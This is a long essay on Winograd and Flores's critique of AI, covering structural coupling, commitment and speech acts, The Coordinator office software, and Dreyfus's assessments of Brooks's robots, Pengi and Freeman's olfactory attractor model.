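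Maturana used the term *structural coupling* for the long history of interactions through which an organism and its surroundings come to fit each other. Each interaction changes the organism a little, and its surroundings change too. A frog that snaps at small dark spots will eat well wherever most of those spots are flies. An observer may say that the frog has a representation of a fly, but for Maturana this is the observer's way of describing a successful history of interactions. He compared the nervous system to a pilot landing on instruments alone. The pilot's friends congratulate him on a beautiful landing in fog, but he has only kept certain dials within certain limits.

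An engineer could reply that the dials do represent the runway, in the ordinary sense that they carry reliable information about it, and the pilot would crash without them. The frog's nerve fibres carry information about flies in much the same way. Maturana's argument rules out a detailed inner replica, but it is much weaker against the modest kind of representation that most programs use.

Structural coupling also creates a difficulty for Winograd and Flores's scepticism about machines. If a system can come to fit its surroundings through a history of small changes, without anyone describing those surroundings to it, a machine with such a history might do the same. They considered programs that learn, but a leading example in 1986 was still Samuel's draughts program, whose features people had chosen. They would have needed another argument against a system that works out its own features.

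### Water in the refrigerator

Winograd and Flores use a short invented conversation to apply the same ideas to meaning. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a second person says yes. The first looks and can't see any. The second explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The answer was true by the dictionary definition of "water". Specifying that "water" means a drinkable quantity of the liquid would not fix the definition, because someone might ask the question for another reason. A photographer looking for the source of the damp that had ruined her plates would want to know about a film of moisture on the cooling coils, which is no use to anyone who is thirsty. Winograd says that behind any serious question there is "an underlying background of purposes and understanding" (quoted in Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd*). Winograd and Flores use the word *listening*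 for the interpretation that each hearer makes against this background. On their view, a sentence prompts the hearer to make sense of it rather than carrying its meaning from one head to another, and hearers with different backgrounds may understand it differently.

Bar-Hillel's reader needed facts about toy boxes and pens, whereas the person who mentions the water in the eggplant has enough facts but has ignored the purpose of the question.

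Winograd and Flores accept that people can be wrong about what is in a refrigerator. An obvious objection is that this would be impossible unless language connected with the world somewhere. They hold that conversation needs no objective standard of meaning as long as misunderstandings are fairly rare and speakers are committed to sorting them out when they occur. The thirsty person complains, and the other has to apologise or explain himself. They think this obligation, more than any definition, keeps "water" meaning roughly the same thing to both of them.

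### Speaking as making commitments

The idea that speaking creates obligations comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, and Searle developed it. Austin pointed out that someone who says "I promise to come" is making a promise, not reporting one. Requests, orders and apologies are also *speech acts*, things people do by speaking. Winograd and Flores extend the idea of obligation to plain statements. Someone who says there is water in the refrigerator is committed to backing it up if challenged, perhaps by telling the other person to look, by reasoning from something they both accept, or by naming whoever told her.

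Searle tried to state the conditions under which each kind of speech act succeeds. Winograd and Flores thought this repeated the rationalistic mistake, because what counts as keeping a promise also depends on the background. A colleague who promises a report by Friday and delivers one blank page has not kept the promise, even though nobody said the report had to contain anything. The colleague and the recipient work out what was promised as they go along, usually when something goes wrong.

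Winograd and Flores use "breakdown" for a moment when equipment that people had been using without noticing comes to their attention, as when Heidegger's hammer fails. For example, someone typing a letter on a computer thinks of words and sees them appear on the screen, without thinking about the equipment in between. If a character fails to appear, the writer becomes aware of a keyboard with a stuck key. If the key turns out to be fine, the writer may discover a piece of software called a keyboard handler, which they hadn't known existed.

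The descriptions that people produce at such moments are useful, but each one picks out certain objects and properties and hides the others. Winograd and Flores call this *blindness*. They regard it as unavoidable, since nobody can think about anything without abstracting from it. A person whose description proves inadequate can return to the situation and describe it differently, but a program has to work within the description its programmer gave it beforehand. If somebody put a block made of ice on SHRDLU's table, the program would go on reporting a block in the same place after it had melted, because blocks in its world have colours, sizes and positions but cannot melt.

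Winograd and Flores advised designers to give up imitating people, whose flexibility programs could not match, and to concentrate on "anticipating the breakdowns that will occur" when people use their tools. They applied this advice in The Coordinator, an office program that tracked the commitments people made to one another.

### Why a program cannot understand

Winograd and Flores's most distinctive claim is that computers cannot understand language. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

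1. To speak is to commit oneself. Anyone who makes a promise, a request or a statement becomes answerable for it.
2. To understand what somebody says is to take part in this. The hearer becomes answerable for how she takes it and what she does about it.
3. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on a commitment.
4. A program carries out what its builders wrote. If it prints a promise or a statement, they are answerable for it, and the program is only the medium through which they speak.
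5. So a program cannot commit itself, and therefore it cannot understand language.

Dreyfus expected any program that can't pick out what is relevant, or lacks a body, to do something stupid sooner or later, and anyone can check whether it does. The commitment argument makes no prediction about mistakes. Its fourth step would apply even to a program that answered every question about water in refrigerators correctly. Successes like those that damaged Dreyfus's forecasts therefore don't count against the argument, but an engineer can't use it to predict what a program will be able to do. Winograd and Flores's doubts about machine translation came from their claims about background and blindness. A program's performance could refute those doubts, and later systems largely overcame them.

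The fourth step describes quite accurately how people treat programs. In 2024 a passenger complained to a tribunal in British Columbia that Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. It held the company that operated the program responsible, whoever had written it, an amendment Winograd and Flores could easily accept. It is less clear whether people *must* treat programs this way, since courts already hold companies to their contracts, and a company is not a person either, though there are always people behind it.

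The second step is the weakest. An eavesdropper can understand every word of a conversation without becoming answerable to either speaker. A court interpreter has to understand a witness's testimony, but she answers only for the translation. Winograd and Flores could reply that both make commitments in the rest of their lives and learned the language by doing so. That is a reasonable account of how humans come to understand, but it leaves open whether something could come to understand in another way.

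### The reviews of 1987

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book in 1987, followed by a response from Winograd and Flores. The reviewers were André Vellino, who worked on automated reasoning; Stefik and Bobrow (1987, *T. Winograd and F. Flores, Understanding Computers and Cognition*); Suchman (1987, *Understanding computers and cognition*); and William Clancey, who had spent years on teaching programs based on MYCIN. Bobrow had designed a language for representing knowledge with Winograd, and the book rejected that work.

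Clancey's (1986) *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition*, subtitled "a favorable interpretation", is the most sympathetic of the detailed criticisms. Clancey found Winograd and Flores' case against knowledge as stored representations convincing, but he thought they seriously understated the role of representations when people stop to reflect before acting, and ignored how useful expert systems could be in practice. In their response, Winograd and Flores quoted with approval his remark that the book was "anti-illusion, not anti-technology". This meets his point about usefulness, since they never said that such programs were useless, only that people should not mistake them for experts, but it leaves his point about reflection unanswered. They allow that representations appear when smooth activity breaks down, but a chess master also uses them to calculate a line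 of play, which is a central part of her skill.

Another objection was that nobody could say exactly what the rationalistic tradition was, or who belonged to it. Winograd and Flores answered that people take part in a tradition without choosing or designing it, and that it would be foolish to ignore the rationalistic tradition's power "because it cannot be precisely defined". This is a fair point about traditions in general, since nobody can define the Renaissance precisely either, but it makes it difficult to test the charge that they were attacking a caricature. The charge has some force, because their three steps fit the General Problem Solver and most expert systems well, but are a poorer fit for the work of researchers who were already studying ambiguity and context.

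There was also a dispute about whether the background is a very large set of beliefs, desires and dispositions. Such a set might be tedious to write down, but programs already store things of that kind. Winograd and Flores replied that the background is not such a set, because people live in it and form beliefs from it when a situation requires them. This is Heidegger's reply to the engineer who wants to label the hammer, and it is open to the same doubts.

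Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, was closer to Winograd and Flores than most AI researchers were, and they drew on her work. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* used video recordings of people struggling with a photocopier's built-in help system to argue that people consult and revise plans as they act, rather than carrying them out like programs. Her evidence is stronger than Winograd and Flores's, because recordings can show how often a word's meaning shifts with the speaker's purpose and what people do about it, while their eggplant example shows only that such shifts are possible.

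Winograd and Flores gave the reviewers a general answer by applying their theory to the reviews. They said that language evokes an understanding in a listener who already has a background, rather than conveying information, and that this was why readers had interpreted their book so differently. They added advice from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who told students to look first for the apparent absurdities in an important text and ask how a sensible person could have written them. This is good advice for readers but too convenient as a defence, because any disagreement becomes further evidence for the theory, and a critic who has found a real gap in the argument gets the same reply as one who has misread it.

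The most important gap is in the second step, which makes commitment part of what "understanding" means. Only responsible persons can make commitments in this sense, so critics charge that the book rules out computer understanding by definition, without needing to examine any program, when it ought to show that computers can't understand. Winograd and Flores half concede this in the preface, where they explain that they take up questions such as "Can computers understand language?" to dissolve them rather than to offer new answers. On that reading, they are recommending a use of the word "understand" that keeps attention on who is responsible for what a program prints. There are good practical reasons for the recommendation, but it can't also be a discovery about the limits of computers, though the book often presents it as one.

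### From commitment to care

Winograd has since put more weight on care. In December 2024 he wrote a short piece, "Machines of Caring Grace", for *The AI We Deserve* (Morozov, Eno and colleagues, 2024), a forum in *Boston Review*. The writer Evgeny Morozov had argued that AI research was too preoccupied with efficiency and problem-solving and had neglected playful, goalless kinds of intelligence. Winograd replied that Morozov had left out care, which gives human life its meaning and "is not a form of intelligence". He quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is "that computers don't give a damn", and said this was as true of language models as of the older programs.

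Care may fill a gap in the 1986 argument, whose third step said that only responsible beings can make commitments but didn't explain why a program couldn't become one. Being held responsible may mean little to something that has nothing to lose. A person who breaks a promise risks her friends' trust and her own self-respect, whereas the Air Canada chatbot risked nothing. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, restates the argument for language models in similar terms, relying on both care and the capacity to take responsibility.

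Winograd illustrates the absence of care by comparing AI to a bureaucracy. A familiar example is the official who says "I understand your concern, but" and then cites the rules. The comparison works well as a warning, but it weakens the claim that understanding requires care, because the official understands the words and just doesn't let them affect what he does. If a person can understand without caring on a given occasion, then care is at most a condition for having a life in which words matter, and a critic can again ask why a system without such a life could not understand them.

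Winograd has been fairly consistent since. In *What's up with AI*, a talk at the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) listed ten things that might separate humans from computers, including consciousness, understanding and belief, and then added care. His worries about AI included people "abandoning responsibility". He also doubted that engineers could align AI with general human values, because caring is something people do and could not write out as a list. He preferred an incremental approach, with guardrails against particular kinds of response. The same year, Research Network for Philosophy and Technology's *Commentaries* published an interview with him titled "LLM has a representation of care, it doesn't care".

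In the summer of 2026 Winograd told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that AI was "tremendously useful in an operational sense". He advised against using it where human care is what really matters, and said the great threat was a "hollowing out of humanness", in which people become like machines because they are used to dealing with them. His advice is about what people should hand over to AI, and it doesn't depend on any limit to what programs can do. A hospital could accept that a program diagnoses better than its doctors and still want a doctor to tell the patient.

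## The Coordinator: software designed from Winograd and Flores's theory

The Coordinator, an office program that Winograd helped design, carried messages between colleagues and tracked what they had promised one another, but did not try to interpret what they wrote. Flores's company, Action Technologies of Emeryville, California, sold it for IBM personal computers in the 1980s. Winograd's *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (1987) explains that people interpret the language, and the program deals only with what they explicitly declare, such as that a message is a request. The full text of a request might be "Noon?", which is clear enough between two people who often have lunch together.

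### A request as a state machine

According to the theory of commitment behind the program, people coordinate their work by making requests and promises. Winograd and Flores called the basic pattern the *conversation for action*. It is a state machine with two roles, a requester and a performer, and nine states, each of which allows only certain moves.

| State | Whose turn | Usual moves |
|---|---|---|
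| Not started | Requester | Request |
| Requested | Performer | Promise, counter-offer or decline |
| Countered | Requester | Accept (which makes it promised), counter again, or cancel |
| Promised | Performer | Report completion |
| Reported done | Requester | Declare satisfaction, or reject the report (which makes it promised again) |
| Satisfied | Nobody | None |
| Declined, or withdrawn before any promise | Nobody | None |
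| Performer cancelled the promise | Nobody | None |
| Requester withdrew after the promise | Nobody | None |

Either person can also back out or propose different terms when it is the other's turn.

Suppose that on Monday Ana, who designs pumps, asks Ben in the machine shop for 40 steel brackets by Friday, with 8 mm mounting holes instead of the usual 6 mm. Ben sees that the flange is only 14 mm wide, so the larger hole would leave 3 mm of metal on each side. He counter-offers a wider flange, ready the following Wednesday. Ana accepts, which turns his offer into a promise. On Wednesday he reports that the brackets are done, but Ana finds bare steel. The old brackets were always painted, and the pumps stand in damp rooms. She rejects the report, and the conversation returns to the "promised" state. Ben paints the brackets and reports again on Thursday. Ana declares herself satisfied, and the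 conversation closes.

Neither of them had mentioned paint. Winograd uses the term *conditions of satisfaction* for what the requester needs before she will count a request as met. He holds that these conditions depend on how each person understands the request, as the meaning of "water" did in the refrigerator example. The state machine doesn't settle who was right about the paint. It records only that the matter is still open and that Ben has the next move. It doesn't represent the machining either, because every move in it is something a person says, writes or lets pass in silence.

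### What users saw

To send her request, Ana would have opened a menu headed "Converse" and chosen "Request". The program prompted her for a recipient, anyone to copy in, a keyword for grouping related conversations and a short heading. It then displayed "What is your request?", and she could type anything. Finally, it prompted her for three optional dates: when she wanted a reply, the finished job and an alert.

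Ben would have chosen Answer and seen eight options. Four of them were Promise, Counter-offer, Decline and Report-completion, the last in case he had already done the job. The other four let him acknowledge the message, send an interim report, commit to deciding by a certain date, or write a free-form note, all without changing the state of the conversation. If he chose Promise, the program wrote "I promise to do as you request", which he could edit or send as it was. After that, Decline disappeared from his menu, but he could still cancel his promise, with or without making a new one.

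The program also organized its records by conversation and state, whereas ordinary email handled each message separately. Ben could list the conversations in which someone was waiting for his answer, the promises he had made, or everything due on a given day.

In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) also aimed to teach people to notice commitments even away from the computer. They expected that choosing between "offer" and "request" all day would do this. A patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for structuring and managing human communications*, describes tables that list which moves each participant may make in each state.

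### In the office

Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, tried the first version with 15 employees who did different jobs in different places. De Michelis (1990), in *Computer Support for Cooperative Work*, reports that they attended a four-hour course and that each then needed at least two more hours of individual help. The evaluators measured how well the program worked but did not manage to test the theory of language behind it, as they had hoped. Employees' ratings on scales between opposite words showed one change for the worse, and their comments were far more negative. They disliked the program's vocabulary and its emphasis on action, and were not convinced that it was worth the trouble of learning.

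De Michelis mainly blames the amount of training the program required, while the evaluators also wanted a better interface and more flexible terms. A trial of 15 people can't separate these causes or show whether the theory was at fault.

Digital Equipment Corporation had a more encouraging result in 1985, when it tried a similar program of its own with a team that looked for improvements to existing products. Engineers there often discussed whether a design change would work without involving the people who discussed whether the factory could make it, which wasted a lot of effort. According to De Michelis, the most interesting finding was that people hardly realized that most of their conversations involved a commitment. This supports Winograd and Flores's claim that commitments usually go unnoticed, although people using a program built around commitments are likely to find many.

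Flores and colleagues also report resistance to The Coordinator. Some new users found it regimented, and critics called such programs "missionary software". When Action Technologies adapted it for Italy, the programmers learned to avoid the Italian word for "request", because only the government requests things there and other people "invite". Flores and colleagues pointed out that anyone could ignore the categories and send a free-form note, but admitted that this was not a complete answer. Once a program has a Request option, a message sent without it suggests that the sender is not making a request.

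Many users took the free-form route to some degree. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argues that people used some of the program's features and ignored others as it suited them, citing a 1986 field experiment by Bonnie Johnson and colleagues and the research of Christine Bullen and John Bennett, who also wrote *Groupware in practice* (1990). Winograd and Flores had reported that participants in large software projects said the program had greatly improved their productivity. Both can be true, since a program can help people who use only some of its features, but its success would then owe less to the theory than its designers thought.

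### Suchman's charge and Winograd's reply

Suchman thought the problem was more basic than poor training. She presented her paper at a conference in 1993, and the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* published it in 1994 with a reply from Winograd. She argued that a program built on fixed categories of speech brings with it "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". Employees already have elaborate ways of judging what their colleagues mean. The Coordinator replaced these with a short list of categories that Winograd and Flores had declared universal, and it kept a record that people could later use to hold one another to account.

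Suchman took her model of resistance from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who described how some young people whom adults classified as "teenagers" called themselves "hotrodders" instead and enforced their own rules about cars and dress on one another. On this view, an employee who ignores the menu may be refusing a category that somebody else has imposed. Suchman also noted that the designers recommended the program as a cure for panic and confusion at work, but admitted that it succeeded best where people were already confident about their position and authority. She concluded that it reproduced an established order and did little to help people create a new one.

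In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) answered with the story of his grandfather, who started a small business and kept the takings in his pocket. When the business grew, he needed proper accounts, partly because the tax authorities would not accept his memory as evidence. If every firm invented its own bookkeeping, firms could not settle accounts with one another. Winograd argued that commitments are similar. People who see one another every day can manage them informally, but a company with 10,000 employees around the world can't. He concluded that such a company needs standard procedures, and that the only question is which ones suit the work.

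He also conceded that explicit categories suit some work better than others, and reported that they had worked much better for managing engineering change orders at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that the people who do the work must help design the categories, and that it is dangerous to think any such scheme captures everything that matters to them.

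The bookkeeping analogy is a good argument that large organizations need some explicit scheme, but not that they need this one. Flores and colleagues had also made a bolder claim, which Winograd repeated in his reply, that The Coordinator made explicit a structure already present in all coordinated work. Michael Lynch, another contributor to the debate, separated that claim from the practical one that people can usefully agree to work by such a structure. The analogy supports only the practical claim, since nobody thinks that people without ledgers, such as Winograd's grandfather, were keeping them unconsciously.

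Suchman's side has little evidence. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) acknowledged that she had worked from the designers' writings and had not studied the program in use. She restated her question as who gets to define the categories, and for whom. She thought that people in the same organization want different things, and that Winograd had mistaken the manager's point of view for everyone's when he wrote of what is "effective" for an organization.

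The British insurer GRE's use of The Coordinator shows that her question doesn't always have the answer she expected. GRE installed the program at 25 sites in the United Kingdom and one in Germany, partly so that branch managers could chase commission payments. According to De Michelis, a manager would ask head office for a cheque and require a reply by the next day, and the program logged any delay that head office didn't explain. Branches could use this record to hold head office to account. But both parties were probably managers or their staff, and the program was also meant to help branches carry out head office's policies. Whether such a record is used to discipline the weaker party or protect it depends largely on who can make requests and who can safely decline them, and the program's menus don't determine that.

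### Making a practice explicit in advance

Winograd and Flores had criticized AI programs for working within a description fixed beforehand, but The Coordinator had a fixed description too. They held that people usually spell out what they are doing when something breaks down, yet The Coordinator asked users to do so with every request, when usually nothing had gone wrong. Their best defence is that in a large office the trouble comes later, when someone discovers that "fine" meant only "I've read this", and a label at the start guards against this with little effort.

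The fault does less harm here than it did in AI. SHRDLU had no way to take into account anything its categories left out, but people using The Coordinator could still write such things in ordinary English, as Ana could about the paint. The Coordinator handled deliberate vagueness badly. Flores and colleagues give the example of someone in an unstable organization who suggests an action to see whether anybody will take it up. With The Coordinator, she first had to decide whether the suggestion was a request.

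Winograd saw the same danger in other people's systems. He described a hospital program that records each patient's diet as one choice from a list, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". When the hospital introduces low-cholesterol versions of these diets, the staff have to double the list, and the next refinement makes it longer still. He also cited Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian children's ward, where nurses once spent almost four hours comparing medicine records. At most 30 minutes of this was effective paperwork, and most of that half-hour went on small conversations in which the nurses found, for example, that someone had forgotten a test. A program that kept the records consistent would have saved the time but removed the occasion for these conversations. Winograd recommended leaving room for notes and letting workers reinterpret the categories. The Coordinator handled notes well but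 did poorly at letting workers reinterpret its categories, and the Pacific Bell evaluators made much the same criticism when they asked for more flexible terms.

### What lasted

Action Technologies moved towards work that already followed regular procedures. Winograd reported that by 1994 it sold a tool with which people could draw their own procedures as diagrams. Developers had also built successful programs for processes such as hiring on Lotus Notes, a system for sharing documents. Managers and lawyers had long required records of such processes, so explicit steps were less of an imposition.

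Separating "reported done" from "satisfied" is now common. For years, the default procedure in the issue tracker Jira was for a programmer to mark a fault as resolved and for someone to then close or reopen it. Jira's designers may not have taken the idea from Winograd and Flores, since anyone who has received unfinished work that was reported as done might think of it.

Software has since taken over the labelling that users disliked. In 2004 William Cohen and colleagues trained programs to recognize requests and commitments in email, and by 2025 meeting software routinely listed who had agreed to do what. Users no longer have to choose from a menu, but this reverses the Coordinator's design principle. Ben now has to check whether a program has recorded a promise he didn't mean to make.

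Researchers borrowed directly from speech act theory to design how programs deal with one another. In a standard request procedure published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents around 2000, a program that receives a request agrees or refuses and, if it agrees, later reports success or failure. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025 to let AI agents from different companies give each other tasks, has a similar set of states, including submitted, working, waiting for input, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The resemblance probably comes from the shared problem of assigning tasks to others, not from Winograd and Flores. The 2025 protocol has no separate state for a counter-offer or for the requester's acceptance of the work. The agent that does the job marks it completed, and nobody can reopen it after that. A requester who finds a defect has to start a new task.

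## Robots and programs built to answer the critique

AI researchers were still dismissing Dreyfus in the mid-1980s. In Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), Roger Schank of Yale explained Dreyfus's objections by saying "he's a mystic". Simon had already called them "garbage". In March 1986, some graduate students invited Dreyfus to speak at MIT's AI laboratory, where Papert had written *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Patrick Winston, who had succeeded Minsky as director, allowed the talk, which Dreyfus called "Why AI Researchers Should Study *Being and Time*".

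Some students were receptive to the critique because their own research had stalled. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls that every thesis topic he tried as a student led back to a solution somebody had already published. He filled notebooks with everyday episodes, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal while he washed up, and found that hardly any of them resembled planning as AI described it. He went looking for people who claimed to know what was wrong with the field, and Dreyfus and Suchman got him reading Heidegger. At first he read *Being and Time* as a specification for a machine and could not understand it. When he later tried to explain these ideas to his colleagues, they told him that if his alternative was so good, he should write a program that beat theirs.

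The main examples in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) are Rodney Brooks's robots, a program called Pengi, and a model of the rabbit's sense of smell. Dreyfus thought the robots and Pengi had avoided the relevance problem and that the rabbit model might point to a solution.

### Brooks's robots

Earlier robots took camera pictures, built a map from them, planned a route across it and followed the plan. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the map was wrong. Brooks, also at MIT, thought the map was the mistake and that a robot could simply keep looking, since "the best model of the world is the world itself".

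His first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control. The bottom layer treated each echo as a push, stronger from nearby objects, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push, so it backed away from anyone who approached. The middle layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so. The top layer looked for distant open space and steered towards it. All three ran at once, and a higher layer could override a lower one. The layers turned sonar readings into wheel movements without building a map.

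A later robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices. When its arm found something can-shaped, it placed its two fingers on either side. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the arm drew back whenever the hand had closed on something. No part of Herbert signalled to another what it had done. If a person put a can straight into the hand, Herbert would carry on correctly from there, because each part responded to the current situation and not to a record of earlier steps.

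Brooks denied that he had taken any of this from Heidegger, though he later credited Dreyfus with being right about the importance of the body. Dreyfus called the work an important advance and compared the robots to ants. They respond to fixed features of their surroundings, which always mean the same to them. Herbert, for example, would take a can that somebody was keeping as a souvenir. Brooks had left learning to future research, so what was relevant to his robots never changed, and Dreyfus concluded that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". This objection is fair, though it doesn't show that the robots were bad at collecting cans. Dreyfus had made the same objection to hand-written hierarchies of contexts: the relevance comes from the programmer.

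In 1993 Brooks's group set out to build a humanoid robot called Cog, short for "cognitive". According to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, Brooks was inspired by Commander Data from *Star Trek*, and Cog was to learn intelligence by interacting with the world. Dennett, in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, listed speech, hand movements guided by the eyes, and various kinds of self-protection among its planned abilities. By the end of the decade, according to *The cog project* (1999), the group had built an upper-body robot with 21 degrees of freedom. It could see, hear, feel touch and sense its own balance and posture, and it had routines for coordinating its eyes with its movements. It never acquired anything like the abilities on Dennett's list, and it ended up in a museum.

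Dennett told Dreyfus that the Cog team had been making progress towards all its goals but had run short of graduate students. Dreyfus answered that students don't leave a project that is making progress. That is a poor argument, since students also leave when they finish their doctorates, and several of Cog's went on to academic careers. Dreyfus's better argument was that Dennett had assumed insect and human intelligence lie on one scale, so that any improvement on an insect counted as progress towards a person. Bar-Hillel had called this the first-step fallacy. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Brooks was less defensive than Dennett. He wondered whether living systems depended on some principle that he and his colleagues had missed, and wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it".

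### The bee I am attacking

Pengi was the first program whose designers openly drew on Heidegger. Agre and Chapman (1987) wrote in *Pengi* that "before and beneath any planning ahead, one continually decides what to do now". As Agre (1988) explains in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, the program played Pengo, a video game in which the player steers a penguin around a screen full of ice cubes. Bees kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking a cube into it, and the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it.

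A conventional program would have given every object on the screen a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and kept a list of their locations. Pengi instead represented objects by their roles, such as *the bee I am attacking* and *the ice cube I am kicking*. Agre called these representations *deictic*, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. If Pengi attacked one bee and then another, it represented both as *the bee I am attacking*, so anything it could do about the first it could also do about the second.

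Six movable markers kept track of which thing had which role. One stayed on the penguin, a second on the current bee, a third roamed over moving objects looking for a more interesting bee, and a fourth tried out nearby ice cubes. A simulated visual system reported simple facts about the marked things, such as whether two were in line or had empty space between them. These facts went into a few hundred logic gates with no memory of their own, and out came a joystick movement or a kick. In plain words, the gates for a simple attack worked like this:

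- The marked cube is worth kicking if there is empty space between it and the bee, if it isn't already moving, and if the bee isn't both nearer to it than the penguin and heading for it.
- If the penguin is not in line with the cube, move it into line.
- If it is in line, move it towards the cube.
- If it is next to the cube, kick.

Pengi worked all this out again at every tick of its clock. If the bee flew off, the conditions failed and the attack stopped, with no plan to cancel. Its best trick was to kick one cube so that it stopped against another, in line with a bee, then go round behind the cube and kick it again. Pengi made the second kick because the penguin, the cube and the bee were now in the right places, whereas a planning program would make it because it had reached step two. Pengi would have done the same if the cube had got there by accident. Agre reported that the program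 played slightly better than he did and won from time to time, though Chapman, an expert, was better than either.

Dreyfus admitted that on one point Agre had understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself did in 1986. Dreyfus had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of things, equipment, while Agre saw that it is more basically a *for-what*. Someone leaving a room in a hurry simply goes out, without experiencing the door at all. Pengi's roles capture some of this, because they identify a bee only by what it is currently doing.

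But Dreyfus complained that Agre had then turned these for-whats into fixed functions with a fixed response to each, and that Pengi learned nothing from playing. Agre's own account supports this complaint. In the code for switching to a more interesting bee, "more interesting" means nearer to the penguin. Agre remarks that one might add many more conditions, but he or Chapman would have had to add them. The visual system also came with bees, penguins and cubes already sorted.

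Vera and Simon (1993) argued in *Situated Action* that this sort of work was not an alternative to symbolic AI. On their view, *the bee I am attacking* is a symbol like any other. Agre had foreseen a similar objection and answered that one could call his roles variables only by using the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". He has a point, because the roles do a different job from names like BEE-34 and make a much simpler machine possible. But he himself called the roles representations. Pengi shows that a program can play a fast game without a stored model of the world, but not that a program can do without representations, which is what Dreyfus wanted.

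Agre himself came to criticize Pengi, writing in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* that it "did not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped". Pengi had no body and so no particular location, and everything on the screen might matter at any moment. People making breakfast have an easier task because things stay where they put them, and their hands and eyes can deal with only a little at once. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill studied the habits by which an agent keeps its surroundings orderly, and how much computation this saves. This is closer to Heidegger's workshop than Pengi's video game was, though the researchers had again worked out which habits would help.

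### What a rabbit smells

Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, spent years recording electrical activity from the brains of alert rabbits, much of it from the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose. He found that a familiar smell produced a pattern of activity across the whole bulb, rather than switching on a few cells specific to that smell.

Freeman explained these patterns with *attractors*. Imagine a ball on a surface with several hollows. A ball placed anywhere in a hollow rolls to its lowest point, which is the attractor. In the model, the ball's position represents the state of the whole bulb, and a sniff places the ball in one of the hollows. A faint whiff of carrot and a strong one place it in the same hollow, so they lead to the same result. When a sniff leads to something the rabbit needed, the connections between cells that were active together grow stronger,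 and a new hollow forms. This also alters the existing hollows. In one experiment, rabbits learned the smell of sawdust and then the smell of banana, and when they smelled sawdust again, its pattern had changed.

Dreyfus thought this might be how a brain produces Merleau-Ponty's intentional arc, the feedback loop between skill and perception. In his human example, as people learn their way around a city, the streets come to look different to them and they feel drawn to certain turnings, without looking up a list of facts. In the same way, the rabbit's experience with carrots is preserved in the shape of the hollows, which determines how the next carrot affects it. Freeman held that the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, and that the brain discards the details of the stimulus once they have selected a pattern. So the rabbit never has to work out what neutral data means.

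Dreyfus also found a match in Freeman's model for *maximal grip*, Merleau-Ponty's name for the way people adjust themselves until they have the best hold on a situation. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until it looks right. She has no ideal distance in mind, only a sense of tension that eases as she nears the right spot, much as the ball rolls downhill without a description of the bottom. Merleau-Ponty wrote of reaching an equilibrium, but in Freeman's model the brain drops into one hollow only for a moment before moving to the next. Dreyfus accepted this correction and agreed that skilled people don't come to rest either.

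The resemblance is loose, since many physical systems settle into low points and most of them have no skills. Dreyfus noted that Freeman did not claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor, and that the model doesn't explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot and eats it. To explain that, he proposed adding reinforcement learning with a critic, roughly the method Sony later used to train Ace. The patterns also seem to be representations, at least in the modest sense in which the dials of Maturana's pilot are.

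### Windows, chalk and goldenrod

Dreyfus used Freeman's model to argue that the frame problem never arises for people. A teacher in a familiar classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners. When the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She doesn't have to infer that writing "open windows" on the board leaves the windows shut. Her experience has shaped what stands out to her, and when something changes, she treats everything else as unchanged except what she knows from experience to check.

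Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's remark that things at the edge of the visual field "summon" attention to explain how people notice that a different situation has become relevant. He thought situations that have mattered before are always faintly present and pull at a person as neighbouring hollows might pull at a ball. In Freeman's model, the whole landscape also collapses and forms again with each sniff, so the rabbit never gets stuck in one hollow. Dreyfus now felt able to return to the example of the horse allergic to goldenrod. He wrote that it "no longer seems a mystery" that anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else.

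Dreyfus claims too much here. His account explains why things that have mattered before stand out when they matter again. The goldenrod is a hard case because it has probably never mattered before. A bettor who spots it connects what she knows about allergies with what she can see beside the track, and no hollow formed at earlier races contains that connection. Freeman's evidence came from rabbits telling apart a few smells they had been taught. Extending it to a person's ability to see how any fact bears on any other looks very much like the first-step fallacy, though Dreyfus did say that Freeman's approach was still a very long way from human intelligence.

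### The dispute with Wheeler

Dreyfus's paper was a review of *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), in which Michael Wheeler had argued that a Heideggerian cognitive science was already emerging, in robotics among other places. Wheeler kept only *action-oriented* representations, which cover just what an action needs, from the agent's own point of view. A robot with an internal signal for "blocked on my left, so turn right" has one, and it needs no map of the room. Pengi's roles are much the same. Wheeler also took up the *extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that thinking can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, a man with memory loss who looks up a museum's address in his notebook, much as other people remember it.

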